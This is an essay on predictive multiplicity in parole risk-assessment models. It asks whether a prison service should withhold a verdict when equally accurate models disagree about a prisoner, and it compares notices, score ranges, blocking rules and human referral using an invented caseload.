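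Suppose a prison service has to decide whether to release Marco. Its model returns "high risk", which would keep him in prison, but 45 of 100 equally accurate models return "low risk". The case for withholding the verdict has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Equally good models give Marco conflicting verdicts.
2. Nothing about Marco favors one of these models over the others.
3. A high-stakes decision needs a reason that concerns the person.
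4. A bare verdict conceals that there is no such reason.
5. The system should therefore withhold the verdict.

### Which conflicts should count

Under the strict definition, models conflict about a person if even one of them gives a different output from the rest. A rule that blocked verdicts whenever models conflicted could block nearly every verdict. In the four-classifier example from Marx and colleagues, it would block all 100 verdicts. With the two million decision trees that Frohnapfel and colleagues listed for the COMPAS data, it would block 52%, and a single differing tree would be enough to block a defendant's verdict.

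Such conflicts would remain even with perfect knowledge. If the prison service knew every prisoner's true probability of reoffending and used a cutoff of 0.50, it would label a prisoner with a probability of 0.55 "high risk". That label would have a 45% chance of being wrong, compared with 55% for "low risk", so reversing the verdict would add only 10 percentage points to the chance of a mistake. If a tenth of all prisoners had this probability, a second model could reverse only their verdicts and have an expected error rate just one point higher. At a tolerance of one point, the second model would count as equally good, although the service would know that the first was better. So disagreement with a model within the tolerance doesn't prove that a verdict lacks a reason.

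The conflict ratio is a milder test because it depends on how evenly the models split. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that models which diverge significantly on a case can't make a meaningful decision about it. They let each institution judge how much conflict is too much for its purposes.

Even with one perfect model, any cutoff treats some almost identical people differently. A prisoner with a probability of 0.499 goes home and one with 0.501 stays. A critic might object that this makes every cutoff arbitrary, but the two prisoners differ slightly in a respect that matters to the decision, and the service applies the same rule to both. Marco's case is different because equally accurate models give opposite answers on the same record.

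The objection to blocking does hold for some conflicts. If all the models' scores for a prisoner lie between 0.48 and 0.52, they agree about his risk and give different verdicts only because the cutoff has to be somewhere. Withholding his verdict would create two new cutoffs, one between "low risk" and no verdict and another between no verdict and "high risk", with almost identical people on either side of each. Blocking is easier to defend if Marco's scores run from 0.25 to 0.70, because the models then disagree about how likely he is to reoffend. A blocking rule should therefore consider the spread of scores as well as the split in verdicts.

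### Whether Marco has a true probability

Marco will either reoffend or not, but the models estimate a probability, and it is disputed whether a single person has such a probability. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys nine conceptions of probability and distinguishes "groupist" from "individualist" approaches. Groupist approaches derive a person's risk from how often something happens in a group, while individualist approaches start from each person's own probability and derive the group's rate.

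The groupist has to decide which group to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Marco is 24 and has a job waiting. Suppose 60% of past prisoners under 25 reoffended, but only 35% of those with a job waiting did. Both figures are correct, and they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) discusses Dawid's point that a person's risk depends on which background facts one chooses. When neither group contains the other, as here, there is no conclusive reason to prefer one.

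Changing the definition of probability may not solve the reference class problem. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that basically all interpretations of probability face some version of it. Even if there were a fact about which group was the right one, people might have no way to discover it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues instead that people construct probabilities and that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. On that view, we don't have to decide whether 60% or 35% is Marco's one true risk.

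This helps less with a Rashomon set, because its models usually have access to the same facts. Jain and colleagues consider a person's true probability unknowable, but they distinguish it from the probability given a set of recorded facts, which we can estimate from data. When two models that use the same facts disagree, they give different estimates of the same quantity, the rate at which people with Marco's record reoffend.

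Sometimes the data can resolve the disagreement. Suppose one model gives prisoners under 25 with a job waiting a 0.60 risk of reoffending and another gives them 0.35. If 138 of the 300 such prisoners in the records (46%) reoffended, both models are clearly wrong about the group. The service should then correct them, as Roth and colleagues propose, before it concludes that it has no reason to prefer either one. But if the records include only six such prisoners, three of whom reoffended, both models remain plausible. Three or fewer of the six would reoffend 46% of the time if the true rate were 60%, and three or more would do so 35% of the time if it were 35%.

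Roth and colleagues describe the reference class problem as closely related to predictive multiplicity. The more facts the service uses to describe Marco, the fewer past prisoners it can compare him with. So the premise that nothing about him favors one model is most plausible if his record is unusual, and the service should have to test that premise.

The case for blocking a yes-or-no output doesn't depend on Marco having a true probability. Even if all probabilities are human constructs, he either leaves prison or stays, and the service needs a reason to use the model that keeps him there.

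### Reasons for choosing a model

When models are equally accurate on the available data, an institution may still have other reasons to prefer one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas want the institution to justify its choice, since accuracy alone doesn't explain why it used the model that rejected someone.

In a 2024 paper that Ganesh and colleagues describe as focusing on simpler and more interpretable models, Cynthia Rudin and other researchers see the abundance of good models as an opportunity. In Catalonia, for example, Singh and Castillo's points-based models came within a percentage point of the balanced accuracy of a much more complex method, and staff can see how they work. An evaluator who can see that Marco's age put him over the cutoff can question whether age should have had that effect.

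These are good reasons for choosing a model, but they aren't about Marco. A service that picks the simplest model can tell him why it uses that model, but not why he should stay in prison when another equally accurate model would release him. Extra goals may not single out one model either. Marx and colleagues still had 102 candidates after looking for similar accuracy across racial groups. They support using such goals to choose between models only if the goals are genuine, not if the developer adopts them just to make the conflict go away.

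### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman reject the idea that institutions owe people nonarbitrary decisions. They consider what a rejected loan applicant might mean by "arbitrary":

- *The decision was unpredictable.* This may wrong her if the lender promised to use certain criteria or led her to rely on them, but then the wrong lies in the broken promise.
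- *No rule governed it.* This complaint doesn't fit an algorithm, which applies a rule every time.
- *There was no good reason for it.* Creel and Hellman take this to mean that the rule served the lender's own goals badly. But a lender has no duty to its applicants to pursue profit efficiently.
- *The lender treated like cases differently.* People are alike or different only in relation to some purpose, so this too becomes a complaint that the rule serves its purpose badly.

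Rejecting her because of her race would wrong her because it is discrimination, not because it is arbitrary. By this standard, a model from the Rashomon set isn't arbitrary, since it serves the institution's goals about as well as any other. Jain and colleagues, including Creel, accept this conclusion but add that relying on one model can still be unfair in other ways, for example when many institutions rely on the same one.

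Creel and Hellman do object to systematic exclusion, in which many lenders or employers reject the same people because they use the same system or train on similar data. Losing access to a whole field of opportunity is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary system can't provide one. They imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One classifier misses only Juan, and an equally successful one misses only Alice. If every employer uses the first classifier, Juan never gets an interview. Creel and Hellman would give both a chance by drawing a classifier at random for each decision, so their argument supports varying the verdicts rather than withholding them.

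Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, argue that respect for the people affected requires decision makers to justify high-stakes decisions. Few people would tolerate an employer who hired by coin toss or by the color of applicants' sneakers, even if rejected applicants could apply elsewhere. They also note that governments often have a legal duty to act on a rational basis, because people can't turn to a competitor.

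Creel and Hellman developed their argument for employment and lending, where a rejected person can usually apply elsewhere. Marco can't apply to another prison service, so one verdict against him rules out any release for now. Even on their account, an exclusion that complete needs a justification. For most prisoners, an accurate model provides one, because the evidence in their records clearly supports one answer. Its verdict resembles a coin toss only for people on whom equally good models split about evenly.

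It is unclear what counts as a reason that concerns the person, because every prediction compares a person with others. Barocas and colleagues, following Frederick Schauer's work on profiling, describe a skilled driver who pays more for car insurance because she owns a red sports car. She may demand that the insurer treat her as an individual. But even if the insurer recorded her driving with a device in her car, it would still have to compare her recordings with those of other drivers. Her real complaint is that the insurer ignored a relevant fact about her, namely her skill as a driver.

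Any reason that concerns Marco must therefore involve other people too. It is more realistic to require the service to consider relevant facts that he could easily supply. Automated systems often have no way to consider such facts. Barocas and colleagues cite a system for deciding whether ill people qualified for a caregiver provided by the state. An assessor answering its question about foot problems recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee. Blocking Marco's verdict makes sense if an evaluator can learn something that the models didn't take into account. Otherwise, blocking only replaces the models' guess with the evaluator's.

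### Notices, scores and the official's own cutoff

A yes-or-no output alone hides disagreement between the models, but the service could disclose the disagreement alongside the output. Marx and colleagues favor this approach. They want developers to report multiplicity just as they report test error, so that institutions can resolve conflicts case by case with input from the people affected. They don't prescribe a general way to do so. This approach suits varied uses better than a universal ban on contested outputs would. However, it depends on officials acting on what they read, and experiments on disclosing uncertainty have had mixed results.

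Withholding the yes-or-no output may change little if officials can still see the score. An evaluator who sees 0.55 and knows the cutoff is 0.50 can conclude "high risk" herself. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of a related problem in Catalonia. In several cases, evaluation teams had lowered a high RisCanvi risk score and explained why, but prosecutors still cited the tool's score as grounds for opposing parole.

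A block meant to change decisions therefore has to withhold the single score as well as the yes-or-no output. If the models are evenly split, the evaluator loses little information, because any one model's score is weak evidence about the outcome when equally accurate models give conflicting scores. The service could still show her the range from 0.25 to 0.70, which makes clear that Marco's record isn't enough to answer the question.

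### Who decides instead

Somebody still has to decide Marco's case, and until then he stays in prison. An institution with limited places also has to turn away people who deserve one. In an example from Jain and colleagues, 25 qualified people apply for 10 places. Reviewing the applications again may reveal relevant differences between the applicants, but 15 of them will still miss out.

Human evaluators also disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of models and 60% of evaluators would rate a prisoner as high risk. Two models drawn at random would agree about him 52% of the time, and so would two evaluators. Sending his case to whichever evaluator is on duty would therefore leave the outcome just as dependent on chance. A panel of three evaluators voting independently would hardly help, since two such panels would agree only 54% of the time.

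A prison service can measure how consistent its evaluators are by having two of them assess the same files separately. In Catalonia, two models agreed roughly 70% of the time on prisoners about whom the models were not unanimous. If two evaluators agreed less often than that on the same prisoners, referring these cases to a single evaluator would make decisions less consistent.

Referral also has to improve accuracy, or at least not reduce it. Singh and Castillo cite research showing that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending, so more referrals could keep more people in prison. They also cite evidence that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured approach but can overrule the model. Blocking the model's output removes part of that structure, so the service should replace it, for example with a list of facts to check.

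But human inconsistency doesn't excuse inconsistent models. Barocas and colleagues reject comparing a model with one person's judgment, because institutions rarely leave high-stakes decisions to one person. They have rules, records and appeals partly because individuals are inconsistent. A model should therefore meet the standard of the whole procedure it replaces. Referral should meet that standard too. In Marco's case, that could mean an interview, written reasons and a right of appeal.

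Blocking a yes-or-no output is easiest to justify where experts can gather new evidence. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest automating diagnoses only when the models largely agree and leaving the rest to medical experts. A doctor who gets no automated diagnosis can often order another test, but a parole evaluator has fewer ways to gather evidence about what a prisoner will do after release.

### Four rules for 1,000 prisoners

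This invented caseload shows whom each rule affects. A prison service has 100 equally accurate models, one of which is its baseline. The service releases prisoners with a low-risk verdict and keeps those with a high-risk one.

| Models that return "high risk" | Prisoners | Baseline returns "high risk" | Would reoffend if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| about 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
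| 90 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| all 100 | 200 | 200 | 150 |

Assume that, among prisoners on whom the models split in the same way, the baseline's verdict doesn't help predict who would reoffend. The service considers four rules:

- *Verdict with notice:* every prisoner gets the baseline's verdict, with a notice if any model disagrees.
- *Score range only:* officials see each prisoner's lowest and highest scores and decide for themselves.
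- *Block above a conflict ratio of 0.3:* the system returns nothing for the 100 prisoners on whom the models are about evenly split, and the baseline's verdict for everyone else.
- *Benefit of the doubt:* the system returns "high risk" only if all 100 models do.

| | Verdict with notice | Score range only | Block above 0.3 | Benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who get a verdict from the system | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
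| Cases left to officials | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| High-risk verdicts | 350 | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| High-risk verdicts that some model contradicts | 150 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| High-risk verdicts for people who would not reoffend | 118 | 0 | 93 | 50 |
| Low-risk verdicts for people who would reoffend | 133 | 0 | 108 | 215 |

With notices, 300 prisoners learn that the models disagree about them, but only the 150 classified as high-risk have a reason to object. If no official acts on the notices, the same people stay in prison as before.

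The score range creates the most work, because officials have to decide all 1,000 cases, including the 700 on which every model agrees. To save time, they may compare the middle of each range with 0.50. That would bring back yes-or-no outputs, but nobody has tested the accuracy of this rule.

Blocking lowers the system's error rate from 25% of all prisoners to 22% of those who still get a verdict. Of the 100 blocked prisoners, the baseline would have released 50, who now have to wait, and kept the other 50, who now get a review. The rule also allows some verdicts that are hard to defend. The baseline rates 10 prisoners as high risk although 90 of the 100 models rate them as low risk. Their conflict ratio is only 0.1 because the ratio measures how evenly the models split, not which side the baseline is on. A service that adopts this rule should also withhold the baseline's verdict whenever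 most of the models contradict it.

Giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt releases 150 more of them than the baseline does, of whom 68 would not reoffend and 82 would. Judged by these outcomes alone, the change is worthwhile only if releasing someone who reoffends is less than about 0.8 times as bad as keeping someone who wouldn't. Most of the 82 who would reoffend, 54 of them, are among the 90 extra people released from the group that 90 of the models rate as high risk. If the service gave the benefit of the doubt only in cases where the models split evenly, it would release 50 more prisoners than the baseline, 25 of whom would reoffend.

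Blocking can also affect one group more than others. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 prisoners are under 25 and that 60 of the 100 blocked prisoners are among them. The system withholds a verdict from 20% of young prisoners but only 6% of older ones. Such a gap is plausible because Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions of violent rearrest about twice as often for African-Americans as for Caucasians. But they counted any conflict, so a threshold of 0.3 would block fewer people and could widen or narrow the gap.

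The effect on young prisoners depends on what happens after the block. If evaluators take two months to reach a case, young prisoners bear most of the delay, including those whom the baseline would have released at once. If evaluators hold careful hearings within days, young prisoners may get better decisions than older ones. A higher threshold for young prisoners would even out the block rates, but some of them would then get verdicts that would be withheld from older prisoners at the same level of disagreement. The service would do better to shorten the wait and publish how many verdicts it blocks in each group and what the evaluators decide.

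The service could also combine blocking with the benefit of the doubt. It would withhold the verdict for the 100 evenly split cases and release each prisoner unless an evaluator found a specific reason not to, such as a recent threat against a victim. Suppose evaluators find such a reason for 40 prisoners, 28 of whom would have reoffended. They then wrongly keep 12 people and release 22 who reoffend, for a total of 34 mistakes, compared with 50 for the baseline. Each of the 40 prisoners who stay also gets an individual reason to dispute. But if only 20 of the 40 would have reoffended, the evaluators also make 50 mistakes, so the reviews make the decisions easier to contest but no more accurate.
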